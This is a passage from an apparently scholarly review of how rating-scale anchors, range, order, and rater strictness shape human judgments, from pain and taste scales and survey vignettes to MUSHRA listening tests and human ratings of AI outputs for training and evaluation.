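Describing the ends of the scale may not even make a difference. Lefcowitz and Wallston (1973), in *Self-Anchoring Scale*, gave psychology students a questionnaire about what they valued in work. Some students defined the ends for half of the items, some defined none, and some filled in both forms. Lefcowitz and Wallston found no evidence that defining the ends changed people's ratings, or that people with different definitions gave different ratings. The second result is hard to reconcile with the straight-line rule,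 unless the definitions differed more in wording than in how good or bad the described ends were.

Pain researchers have found the same puzzle. Many pain scales have a top label such as "worst pain imaginable", so each patient has to supply their own example. Dannecker, George and Robinson (2007), in *Influence and Stability of Pain Scale Anchors*, asked 68 people who held a hand in painfully cold water what event they had in mind for the top of a 0 to 100 scale. When asked again later, 41 per cent named a different event, yet the pain ratings were stable.

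One explanation is that people replaced one terrible event with another that seemed about as bad. If the top of the range moves from 100 to 110 latent units, the rating for a pain of 50 units drops only from 50 to about 45. *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients* gives this explanation some support. Patients in that study gave examples of painful events and scored each one, and they gave many different events 10 out of 10. Another explanation is that people respond to the words "worst imaginable" and think of an event only when a researcher asks for one. In that case, researchers learn little about how people use the scale by asking about the event.

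Changing the wording of the labels has had mixed results. Dannecker and colleagues cite a study of dental patients whose ratings fell as the top label became more extreme, as the straight-line rule predicts. *Optimizing Numeric Pain Rating Scale administration for children* compared top labels such as "very much hurt", "hurt as bad as breaking your arm" and "worst hurt you could ever imagine". The label made no difference when 131 children rated pain in pictures and stories. But when 27 young patients rated their own pain, 70 per cent changed their rating with the label, by 1 to 7 points. This may be because a story about a child falling off a bicycle suggests a number directly, while children in pain have to work out where their own pain belongs on the scale.

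For adults, the randomized trial *Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain?* recommends labeling the top of the scale "extremely severe pain". That label is vaguer than a broken arm, but it doesn't make a patient's score depend on how much pain they can imagine.

### The strongest sensation of any kind

The taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk noticed that ordinary labels could hide a difference between groups of people. Some people, whom she named supertasters, find certain bitter chemicals far more intense than others do. If a supertaster and an ordinary taster both call a cup of coffee "strong", they may mean very different sensations, because they each compare it with the other tastes they know.

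To solve this problem, Bartoshuk defined the top of the scale as the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, such as the glare of the sun or the worst pain, instead of the strongest taste. The table illustrates this with made-up latent values on a scale from 0 (no sensation) to 100.

| | Ordinary taster | Supertaster |
|---|---|---|
| Bitterness of the coffee | 20 | 40 |
| Strongest imaginable taste | 50 | 100 |
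| Rating if the top is the strongest taste | 40 | 40 |
| Strongest imaginable sensation of any kind | 200 | 200 |
| Rating if the top is any sensation | 10 | 20 |

When the top of the scale is the strongest taste, a supertaster's ratings don't show that she tastes more intensely, because her scale also covers a wider range. Her ratings do show the difference if the top means the same intensity for everyone. This shared top stretches the scale, so the method works best on a continuous line, where people can mark small differences.

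The scale also has words along the line, usually with "moderate" at about 17, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 53. Barry Green and colleagues worked out this spacing in 1993 by having people judge the strength of the words using magnitude estimation, the method Stevens had championed. Hardin and Birnbaum's results are a reason to be careful with such spacing, because other examples or a different set of sensations might have changed it.

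People also disagree about where the words belong on a scale. In *What does "moderate pain" mean?*, Becker, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) asked healthy people and people with persistent or recurring pain to place pain words wherever they liked on a line. The participants fell into subgroups that understood the scale differently and also rated painful heat differently. Printing "moderate" at 17 gives everyone the same layout, but someone who would have put the word at 50 may still rate by her own idea of it.

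The more serious weakness is the assumption in the fourth row of the table. If the supertaster's strongest imaginable sensation were 400 instead of 200, both women would rate the coffee 10 and the difference would disappear again. Bartoshuk and colleagues checked their scale against a method in which people compare tastes with the loudness of tones, and reported in 2004 that the two methods showed similar differences between groups of tasters. That is good evidence as long as tones sound as loud to supertasters as they do to other people. Pain is a harder case, because people who have given birth or passed a kidney stone may imagine a stronger maximum, and they may belong to one of the groups that the researcher wants to compare.

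Ordinary adjective scales still work for many comparisons. A person who rates two coffees on the same morning uses roughly the same scale for both. If researchers assign people to groups at random, differences in how people use the scale should be about equal in each group, so they add noise but don't favour either group. Bartoshuk's problem arises when researchers compare groups that already differ in what they can taste or feel.

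Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, make a broader case for simple scales. They followed tens of thousands of people in three countries, using data spanning four decades. People's single-number ratings of how they felt about their lives, homes, partners or jobs predicted what they did next, such as moving house or changing jobs, better than a set of economic and social facts about them. The relationship was also close to a straight line. The ratings could hardly predict so well if everyone used the scale completely differently. But individuals could still differ moderately in how they use it, and so could whole countries or generations.

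In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) tested a labelled magnitude scale alongside ordinary pain scales in three trials with 330 healthy people. In the first two trials, a random half of the participants got a stronger electric shock or a hotter stimulus than the other half. In the third, everyone got the same heat after either a painkilling cream or a placebo. Participants rated their pain on a numerical scale, a plain line and the labelled scale. They then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. The researchers used the extra money each person wanted as a measure of that person's pain.

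The next table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. A positive figure means the group that should have felt more pain scored higher.

| | Electric shock | Heat | Painkiller or placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| Plain line | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Labelled magnitude scale | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| Extra money | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |

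The labelled scale did no better than the other two, and in the third trial pain ratings on all three scales were higher with the painkiller than with the placebo. Garagnani and colleagues suspect that people given the painkiller expected to feel no pain, concluded when they felt some that they had been given the placebo, and exaggerated their ratings.

These trials are not a fair test of Bartoshuk's idea, because random groups don't differ systematically in how they use a scale. In the shock trial, people who gave the shock a higher number also tended to give it a lower mark on the labelled scale, with a correlation of −0.42. Two measures of the same pain should rise together, as they did in the heat trial, so something probably went wrong with the labelled scale in the shock trial.

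Ratings in money did remarkably well, perhaps because people know what ten francs will buy and have no similar experience with a rating of 6 out of 10. But ten francs mean more to some people than to others. Income made no difference in these trials, though most of the participants were students. It might well matter in a hospital ward with both rich and poor patients.

### Training people to use the same numbers

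Another approach, called constrained scaling, is to teach everyone the same scale before they rate anything of interest. Lawrence Ward, Robert West and a colleague developed it in 2000. Ward and Lockhead had earlier studied how listeners carry one day's scale into the next.

It starts from a rule that Stevens proposed for how people put numbers to sensations:

number = *k* × (physical intensity)^*b*

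The constant *k* depends on the size of the numbers a person likes to use, and the exponent *b* on how fast her numbers grow with intensity. A tenfold increase in intensity makes her number about four times as large if *b* is 0.6, but only about twice as large if *b* is 0.3. Untrained people differ a great deal in both *k* and *b*.

In constrained scaling, a person hears tones, gives each a number, and then sees the correct number, calculated from a formula with fixed values of *k* and *b*. Once she has learned the scale, she uses it to rate something else, such as the brightness of a light, without feedback. Tones with feedback still appear in between so that she doesn't return to her old way of assigning numbers.

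Boring (2004) tested the method in 15 short experiments for a thesis, *Cognition and Psychological Scaling*, and found that people carried the trained scale over from one sense to another. Their ratings of coloured lights varied much less than those of people who chose their own numbers. An equal mix of training and test trials worked best. Boring also applied the method to the usefulness of sums of money and to the look of web pages, where it detected differences that free choice of numbers missed.

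However, when trained people switched from one sense to another, their numbers still depended on the range of items they were given. A person who has learned what 50 means for loudness still has to decide which brightness deserves a 50, and an obvious way to decide is to compare the lights she is shown.

The training also assumes that the tones sound the same to everyone. Suppose one listener hears a tone as twice as loud as another does, but the feedback teaches both to call it 50. If a light then seems equally bright to both, and each gives it the number they would give a tone that seems equally strong, the first listener will give it a lower number. Researchers could then mistake a difference in hearing for a difference in sight. They can at least test people's hearing before a study of tones and lights, but it is harder to justify teaching people a loudness scale for rating the look of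 a web page.

### Rating invented people

Survey researchers can add a few questions to a national survey even though they can't train every respondent for an hour. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues proposed that respondents rate short descriptions of invented people, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

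In their best-known example, they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for about 70 years. Respondents also rated the people described in the vignettes, who lacked clean drinking water. The one with the least influence couldn't vote, felt that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. More than 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the correction, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

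The simplest correction uses only the order of the answers. Three vignettes give seven possible positions: below the lowest vignette, level with it, between it and the next, and so on, up to above the highest. The table shows two people who answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Ana | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette with little influence | 1 | 3 |
| Vignette with some influence | 3 | 4 |
| Vignette with much influence | 4 | 5 |
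| Own influence | 2 | 3 |
| Corrected position, from 1 to 7 | 3 | 2 |

Bo gives himself a higher number than Ana gives herself, but he rates himself level with the least influential person in the vignettes, while Ana rates herself above that person. The correction needs no assumption about the width of the categories. It loses precision when someone gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order, because that person's own answer may then fit several positions. King and colleagues also offered a statistical model that estimates how category boundaries vary with age, education or country. With this model, a survey can show the vignettes to only some respondents and apply the correction to the rest.

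Both versions assume response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that a person uses the same scale for herself as for the people in the vignettes. Someone who is modest about herself and generous to strangers violates it. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the trait being rated. A story about a man who can't climb stairs may suggest mild trouble to a reader of 80 and serious illness to a reader of 25. If so, the correction treats a difference in how they understood the story as a difference in how they use the scale.

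Researchers can test response consistency where they have an objective measure. Arthur van Soest and colleagues (2011) asked Irish students to describe their own drinking, report how many drinks they had, and rate the drinking of invented students in vignettes. Correcting the students' descriptions of themselves with the vignette ratings brought them closer to the number of drinks they reported. The same year, Arie Kapteyn and colleagues had people describe and rate their own health, turned each description into a vignette, and later asked the person who had given it to rate it. If people use one scale for everyone, the two ratings should match apart from chance. The evidence for response consistency was clearest for sleep and weaker for other areas of health.

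In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England. To test vignette equivalence, they checked whether the perceived distance between two vignettes varied with characteristics such as education, which it should not do if everyone understands the descriptions alike. To test response consistency, they used detailed measurements of memory and walking to estimate each group's scale without the vignettes. They rejected both assumptions for both mental and physical functioning, although with a less demanding test they could not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

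So vignettes can correct a comparison between people, but they can also introduce a new error, and without an objective measure to check against, researchers may have trouble telling which has happened. When vignettes reverse a result as implausible as the one about China and Mexico, the correction is probably an improvement, but relying on them for a small difference between two age groups would be risky.

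The order of the questions matters too. King and his colleagues first asked people about themselves, so that the vignettes couldn't influence the answer. In 2010 Daniel Hopkins and King reversed the order, and people who had read the vignettes first defined the scale more similarly. The invented people served as anchors supplied by the researchers, like the weights that Rogers's raters lifted. Their influence helped make the answers comparable, although other survey researchers try to prevent such influence.

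### A hidden reference in every set

Sound engineers use supplied anchors most extensively. To compare ways of compressing music, they often use a listening test called MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"). The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets broadcasting standards, first published it in 2001.

A listener can switch freely between the original recording, which is labelled, and up to a dozen unlabelled versions of it. She scores each unlabelled version from 0 to 100, on a scale with five equal bands marked "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Most of these versions come from the systems under test, but one is the original again. Others are anchors that the engineers have deliberately degraded, for example by removing all sound above 3.5 kilohertz, which makes music sound as if it were coming through an old telephone.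 The instructions tell listeners that the original is among the unlabelled versions, so they should give at least one version 100.

Listeners can now replay the sound that defines the top of the scale at any time, so they don't have to imagine or remember it. The hidden original also helps show who is not listening carefully. Under the current rules, engineers discard the scores of anyone who rates it below 90 on more than 15 per cent of the recordings. The spoiled versions give listeners something to rate near the bottom of the scale. Without them, a listener who heard only excellent systems might give the worst of those a 20.

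Because the same anchors appear in every set, engineers can also compare tests. Suppose listeners in one laboratory give the telephone-like version 20 and the original 100, while listeners in another give them 40 and 100. A system that scores 60 in the first laboratory is halfway between the two, and so is a system that scores 70 in the second. In general,

position = (score − low anchor's score) / (original's score − low anchor's score)

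This method uses the straight-line rule again, but with both ends measured instead of assumed. If listeners follow the rule, the method removes differences in level and spread even when the two laboratories have tested different systems.

MUSHRA can't remove the frequency effect, so a system may still score higher when most of the versions beside it are worse than when most are better. Sławomir Zieliński and colleagues tested MUSHRA for biases in two experiments in 2007 and found that scores could shift by as much as 20 per cent. They attributed the shifts to how the versions were spaced in quality and to listeners' habit of spreading their scores over the whole scale whatever they hear. The current rules also require a second anchor of middling quality, which helps to reveal such shifts because its score should stay the same from one set of versions to the next.

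The spoiled versions are also an imperfect measure of badness. Cutting the high notes makes music dull, while heavy compression can make it warble or smear the sound of a drum. Listeners have to decide how much warbling is as bad as a given amount of dullness, and they may disagree.

A MUSHRA score describes how close a version comes to the original, which is not always the same as how good it sounds. A restored version of a crackling old record may please listeners more than the record does, but it can't score above 100. The method also requires an original. Engineers have one for every piece of music they compress, but there is no original to compare with a translation, an essay or a chatbot's answer, so someone has to choose the example that will count as 100.

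## 2017 to 2026: human ratings of AI outputs and the scale effects found in them

A few developers choose an example to mark the top of the scale, but most people who rate AI outputs see only a word or two at each end. Others see no scale and are asked which of two outputs is better.

Asking people to choose between two outputs became the usual way to collect human judgments for training AI systems. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and video games, and asked which clip came closer to the behaviour they wanted. They then trained a reward model on the choices. A choice between two clips has no top category, so raters don't have to decide how good an output must be to earn the highest rating. A rater who prefers an answer with a latent value of 8 to one with a value of 6 will choose it whether the best answer she can imagine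 is a 9 or a 14. But her choice doesn't show whether either answer is good, or how much better one is than the other.

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. To evaluate the finished system, they had people score single summaries from 1 to 7. For overall quality, 1 meant terrible, 4 meant acceptable but with a lot of room for improvement, and 7 meant excellent. They also told raters to give high scores to summaries that were hard to improve, which puts the top of the scale close to "best possible".

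Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) collected both scores and rankings for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters saw between four and nine answers to the same request, scored each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings. In 2023, Meta's raters for Llama 2 chose the better of two answers and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or hardly better.

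Two public datasets from 2024 went back to scoring each answer. For PRISM, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers with a slider that ran from "terrible" to "perfect". "Perfect" is about as extreme as a top label can be, and each person has to decide how good an answer must be to deserve it. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's raters scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Higher scores are better for the first three, but complexity and verbosity have an ideal amount, like the nose widths that Wedell and Pettibone studied, so a high score for either doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

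### What raters read in 2025 and 2026

Graded preferences are now common. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2, people rank two responses "by strength of preference" and explain their choice in a sentence or two. *HEART* (2026), which compares people with chatbots at giving emotional support, uses a five-point preference scale. In *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, listeners compare the naturalness of two recordings on a seven-point scale, from −3 if the first sounds much worse than the second to +3 if it sounds much better.

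A graded preference keeps one advantage of a plain choice, because the middle of the scale clearly means that the two outputs are equally good. The ends are as vague as those of any other scale. Suppose one answer is better than another by 2 latent units. If 2 is the largest gap a rater has seen that day, she may call it "much better", but after several gaps of 6 she may call it "slightly better". The earlier gaps would change the reported strength of her preference but not its direction. This is an inference from the work on weights and occupations, since none of these datasets tests it.

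Single scores remain popular too, especially for speech and images. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, which have a handful of ordered categories. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a report on a model from the South Korean company Naver, describes each category of its speech scale in a sentence. The table compares the ends of that scale with those of three others.

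| Scale | Bottom | Top |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries, 1 to 7 | terrible | excellent |
| PRISM, chatbot answers, slider | terrible | perfect |
| *TTSDS2*, speech, 1 to 5 | bad | excellent |
| *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, speech, 1 to 5 | nearly unintelligible | nearly indistinguishable from a real human voice |

The two speech scales use the same numbers, but a 5 on one may not mean the same as a 5 on the other. A human voice is a good anchor in that everybody has heard one, just as Volkmann's raters could all picture a horizontal line. But once several systems sound human, they all get a 5, so the scale can't show whether listeners enjoy one of them far more than the others.

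The guidelines for image raters in *Z-Reward* (2026) divide each of four qualities, such as realism, into five score levels and illustrate each level with 15 images, for a total of 300. Raters can also compare images made from the same prompt before deciding on a score. In *DARC* (2026), people who score chatbot answers from 0 to 10 first score a shared set of examples and receive feedback. This is a short version of the training used in constrained scaling.

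Some researchers let raters set up the scale themselves. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people watched two kinds of simulated robot and chose how many rating categories to use. They could add categories if they later saw something better or worse than they had allowed for. They used between six and seven on average, with a standard deviation of more than two. This method keeps an exceptional item from having to share the top category with lesser ones, but it also means that different raters' raw numbers can't be compared.

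Some instructions also address ties. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has raters score two texts side by side and tells them that equal scores are "allowed and expected". Without that line, a rater shown two texts might assume that the researcher wants her to report a difference.

### Strict and generous raters

Recent studies of AI ratings strongly suggest that people use the same numbers differently. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for reward models, reports that some raters keep their scores within a small part of a 0-to-100 scale, others spread them out, and others have a higher or lower baseline. Training reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), raters who had received instructions and training still varied a great deal in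 how they scored actual translations.

In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 submissions from teams that had worked with or without AI. The strictest rater gave an average score of 3.05, and the most generous gave 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was close to zero because such differences in level count as disagreement. Yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams had done better. All four also gave higher scores to submissions from an early stage, when teams were searching for ideas, than to those from a later stage, when they were selecting among them.

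The strict rater didn't distort the comparison between teams, because everyone rated everything. In large datasets of AI ratings, each person usually rates only some of the answers, because nobody can read tens of thousands of them. A gap of 2.3 points between raters could then easily hide real differences in quality.

Some raters hardly use the middle of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on training AI to ask good research questions, people scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. More than 85 per cent of the scores were 1 or 5. These raters may have been treating each criterion as a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a question rests on evidence from the paper. Moving an anchor would probably affect such scores less than it affects scores for general quality, though it could still change which questions get a yes.

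### Changing the numbers on the scale

Changing the top number of a rating scale from 5 to 10 or 100 seems to matter much less than changing what that number stands for. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students to score 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot answers, summaries and pairs of sentences. Students could use fractions, so the longer scales didn't allow finer distinctions.

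On a measure of reliability where 1 means perfect agreement, the students' average scores reached 0.957 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.941 on 0 to 10 and 0.953 on 0 to 100. The straight-line rule predicts such similar values, because a person who puts an answer four-fifths of the way up the scale can write 4, 8 or 80. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a similar result from 2011, when Anja Belz and Eric Kow found that continuous and discrete scales led to much the same conclusions about machine-written text.

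Averaging over 12 students hides a good deal of disagreement, though, and many projects have only one or a few people rate each answer. By standard formulas, these figures correspond to reliabilities of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one student. For the chatbot answers alone, the average on the 0-to-5 scale had a reliability of 0.90, which corresponds to about 0.43 for one student. Li and colleagues measured how well the students agreed with each other on each scale, not whether each student put an answer in the same place on all three. The students could therefore all have become stricter on one scale without lowering these figures.

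### Scores and choices

Scoring outputs one at a time can lead to different conclusions from choosing between them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, from 1 to 7. Separately, people chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into preferences, counting a 5 and a 4 as a preference for the first answer, and compared these with the choices. The table gives the percentages for 500 pairs.

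| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats agreed on 40.6 per cent of the pairs, which is poor, since the same totals would produce agreement on about 33 per cent if scores and choices were unrelated. But in most of the mismatches (45 per cent of all pairs), one format gave a tie and the other didn't. Only 14.2 per cent of all pairs were outright reversals.

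Many of the ties arise because the scale is coarse. About 80 per cent of the scores were above 4, and raters gave a large share of the answers a 7. Two answers that both get a 7 count as tied even if the rater clearly prefers one.

A stretched scale can't explain the reversals, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the one with more information, while those who scored them penalised it for being dense and not following the instructions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) connects such cases with preference reversals, a finding from 1971 in which people choose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they turned down. On this view, people partly construct their preferences when asked, and the form of the question affects what they think about.

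Ordinary disagreement between people may explain just as much. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7 per cent agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1 per cent of the time. The two formats therefore differ about as much as two sets of people using the same format, so the 60 per cent disagreement that the paper emphasises is weak evidence that the format itself changes what people think.

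Their other result is harder to explain this way. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from a stronger model. When the judges chose directly, the models trained on choices and scores improved the win rate by 11.2 and 5.3 percentage points, respectively. When the judges gave scores, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The 0.7-point difference is too small to interpret with confidence, but the advantage of training on choices clearly depended on how people judged the results.

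### Lawyers and painting experts

Choosing between outputs often gives a more consistent order than scoring them does. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers evaluated documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The model had been told to write excellent, good and intermediate versions for each task. The lawyers either chose between two versions or scored each against a rubric, a list of points to award and deduct. They chose the version meant to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54.2 per cent of the time. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

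When all the choices for a task were combined, the resulting order of the three versions correlated with the intended order at 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. The gap is smaller for a single lawyer, because combining about 51 choices per task turns a moderate tendency to pick the better version into a nearly perfect order.

The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which version was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the amount by which lawyers chose the better version more often than chance. If so, lawyers would choose the better version only about 56 per cent of the time when both versions were the same length, close to the figure for rubrics. Length may be part of what makes legal work good, so preferring longer versions is not necessarily a bias, but the effect of length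 makes the advantage of choices over rubrics much less certain.

A rubric score also differs from a rating between "poor" and "excellent", because a lawyer who awards a point for mentioning a deadline doesn't have to imagine a perfect document. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, which suggests that the rubrics listed things that all three versions contained. The poor result for rubrics is therefore weak evidence about anchors.

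Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, made a closer comparison, though with Chinese paintings instead of AI outputs. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more on the order of the paintings when it came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it came from scores (0.697), even with equal numbers of each kind of judgment. Zhao and colleagues still needed the scores to tell how good the paintings were, because comparisons within a category put its paintings in order but don't show whether the best landscape is better than the best portrait.

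### Better voices make older voices sound worse

The clearest range effects in ratings of AI outputs come from synthetic speech, where listeners usually score recordings one at a time from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, including some real human voices. They then ran four new tests, using the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems from the first test, respectively. Each of 200 new listeners took only one test, rating overall quality from "very bad" to "very good".

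Nobody in the original test gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but many recordings got a 1 in the new test with only those 11. One system's average fell by 1.28 points, and the largest falls in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11. The best systems changed little, and the largest rise was 0.15 points. The straight-line rule predicts this pattern when the bottom of the range moves up and the top stays the same.

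But listeners didn't stretch their scores as far as they could have, and high scores remained more common than low ones. If they had set the range only by the recordings in front of them, the worst of the 11 systems would have averaged close to 1 and the scores would have spread evenly over the scale. Listeners also bring an idea of bad speech from outside the test, just as Ward and Lockhead's listeners carried over a little of the previous day's scale.

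The figure of 1.28 points probably also exaggerates the effect. It is the largest of many changes, and the researchers chose the systems because they had scored well the first time. Some had presumably been lucky and would have fallen in any second test. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original rank of the system that fell most was unreliable. That system lost 0.89 points in the test with 23 systems and 1.28 in the test with 11, so narrowing the range further appears to have lowered its score by about 0.4 points. Luck in the original test can't explain that difference, although the two later tests had different listeners.

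A narrow range also made it easier to tell good systems apart, because listeners who didn't have to save categories for terrible recordings had more of them for the good ones. The original test found reliable differences in only two of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 best systems, while the test with 11 systems found them in 25. More data can't be the main reason, because the test with 93 systems found 11 reliable differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original.

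Ratings also shift in the other direction when researchers add better systems. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study in which people rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores dropped by a full point and kept their order, but a reliable difference between two of them disappeared. This is very similar to how Sherif and colleagues' students changed their judgments of weights when a much heavier one was added to the task.

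Range effects make it hard to track progress across publications. A speech system called Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in a 2018 study, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, including the voices and the sentences, so range effects may explain only part of the drop. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers not to compare scores from separate tests, and to include the older systems in their own test instead.

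Changing the context sometimes has little effect. In *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), listeners rated three versions of a speech codec, a method for compressing speech, in three formats: the usual MUSHRA test, a version with one recording at a time, and plain category ratings. The versions ranked in the same order in all three formats, and scores in the two MUSHRA formats differed by at most 3.4 points out of 100. The versions were easy to tell apart, and listeners had heard the full range of quality during training. Context probably matters most when raters don't know what to expect and the items are close in quality, as is increasingly the case when people compare the best chatbots.

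### The item before

Raters are also influenced by the item they have just scored. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed scores for machine translations of Spanish news into English. Online workers had scored each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider started in the middle and had marks at the quarters, and the workers had no other guidance about what the numbers meant. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 translations, all in the same order.

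Scores moved toward the previous score (assimilation). Among reliable workers, a previous score that was one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations, after adjusting for translation quality. The effect was about six times as large among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks. It also shrank with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because workers had learned what range to expect. Ward and Lockhead's listeners also shifted their judgments toward the previous tone.

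A simpler comparison gives a larger effect, with translations that followed a good one scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all the workers saw the same order and so their errors went in the same direction. Part of the gap may be chance, though, since this comparison doesn't control for the second translation's actual quality. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the translations in a different random order, so that the effect becomes noise that averages out.

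They found no clear effect in a smaller set of news headlines that people had rated for emotions such as anger and joy. Workers rated six other qualities between ratings of the same emotion, which may have removed the earlier rating's influence. Brewer and Chapman's students likewise stopped showing contrast after one moderate hazard. In two tasks with yes-or-no answers, workers tended to avoid repeating their last answer, so the direction of the effect depends on the task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that people's judgments changed with the order of the items, but they studied ratings of tweets, not AI outputs.

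### An example worth 100

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) reports the experiment on AI outputs that is closest to the early anchoring studies. In it, 77 online workers rated replies from three simple chatbots in 50 Reddit conversations, using any number they liked. About half also saw the reply a person had actually posted, with a note that its value was 100.

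When workers rated readability and coherence on the same screen, their ratings averaged 59 without the human reply and 73 with it. When they rated the two on separate screens, the averages were 61 and 69. The effect was larger for readability than for coherence.

So the ratings moved toward the anchor, whereas in the weight studies they moved away from a remote anchor. The number 100 may have drawn the ratings up, as numerical anchors do. Workers in the other group had no indication that 100 was a sensible score for a good reply, and some may have used much smaller numbers. The human replies may also have been unimpressive, so that workers who had been saving 100 for a brilliant reply raised their scores. Santhanam and colleagues always showed the text and the number together, and they acknowledge that they can't say which one affected the ratings.

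Other work also suggests that a human example can set a low standard. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people rated the outputs of four models along with reference texts, and the reference texts got the lowest scores for overall quality. For speech, *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) suggests that listeners who hear a human recording as the reference mark down synthetic voices for differing from it, even when the synthetic voices are as good or better. That would lower scores without any change in the range.

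An instruction can also change which faults raters look for. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared people who rated only overall quality with people who first checked each text for specific errors. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to those errors. The instruction probably changed the latent value, because the raters noticed or cared about different things. If so, no rescaling of their scores would undo the change.

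Knowing about anchors can affect how listeners rate them. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of processed audio, one group of listeners scored muffled recordings much lower when the recordings served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The anchors were not labelled during the test, but these listeners had heard about anchors in training and could presumably recognise them. Other groups did not show the same bias.

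### The Hunt and Volkmann experiment with chatbot answers

There is direct evidence that scores for AI outputs depend on the quality of the other outputs, the previous item and who is rating. The separate effect of the words at the ends of the scale is still inferred from studies of how people rate slants, colours, occupations and pain. No published experiment seems to have had people rate the same AI outputs while changing only the definition of the top or bottom category, as Hunt and Volkmann did with colours. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) includes a condition that reverses the labels at the two ends, but its raters are AI models. Santhanam and colleagues gave raters an example and a number, but did not vary the quality of the example.

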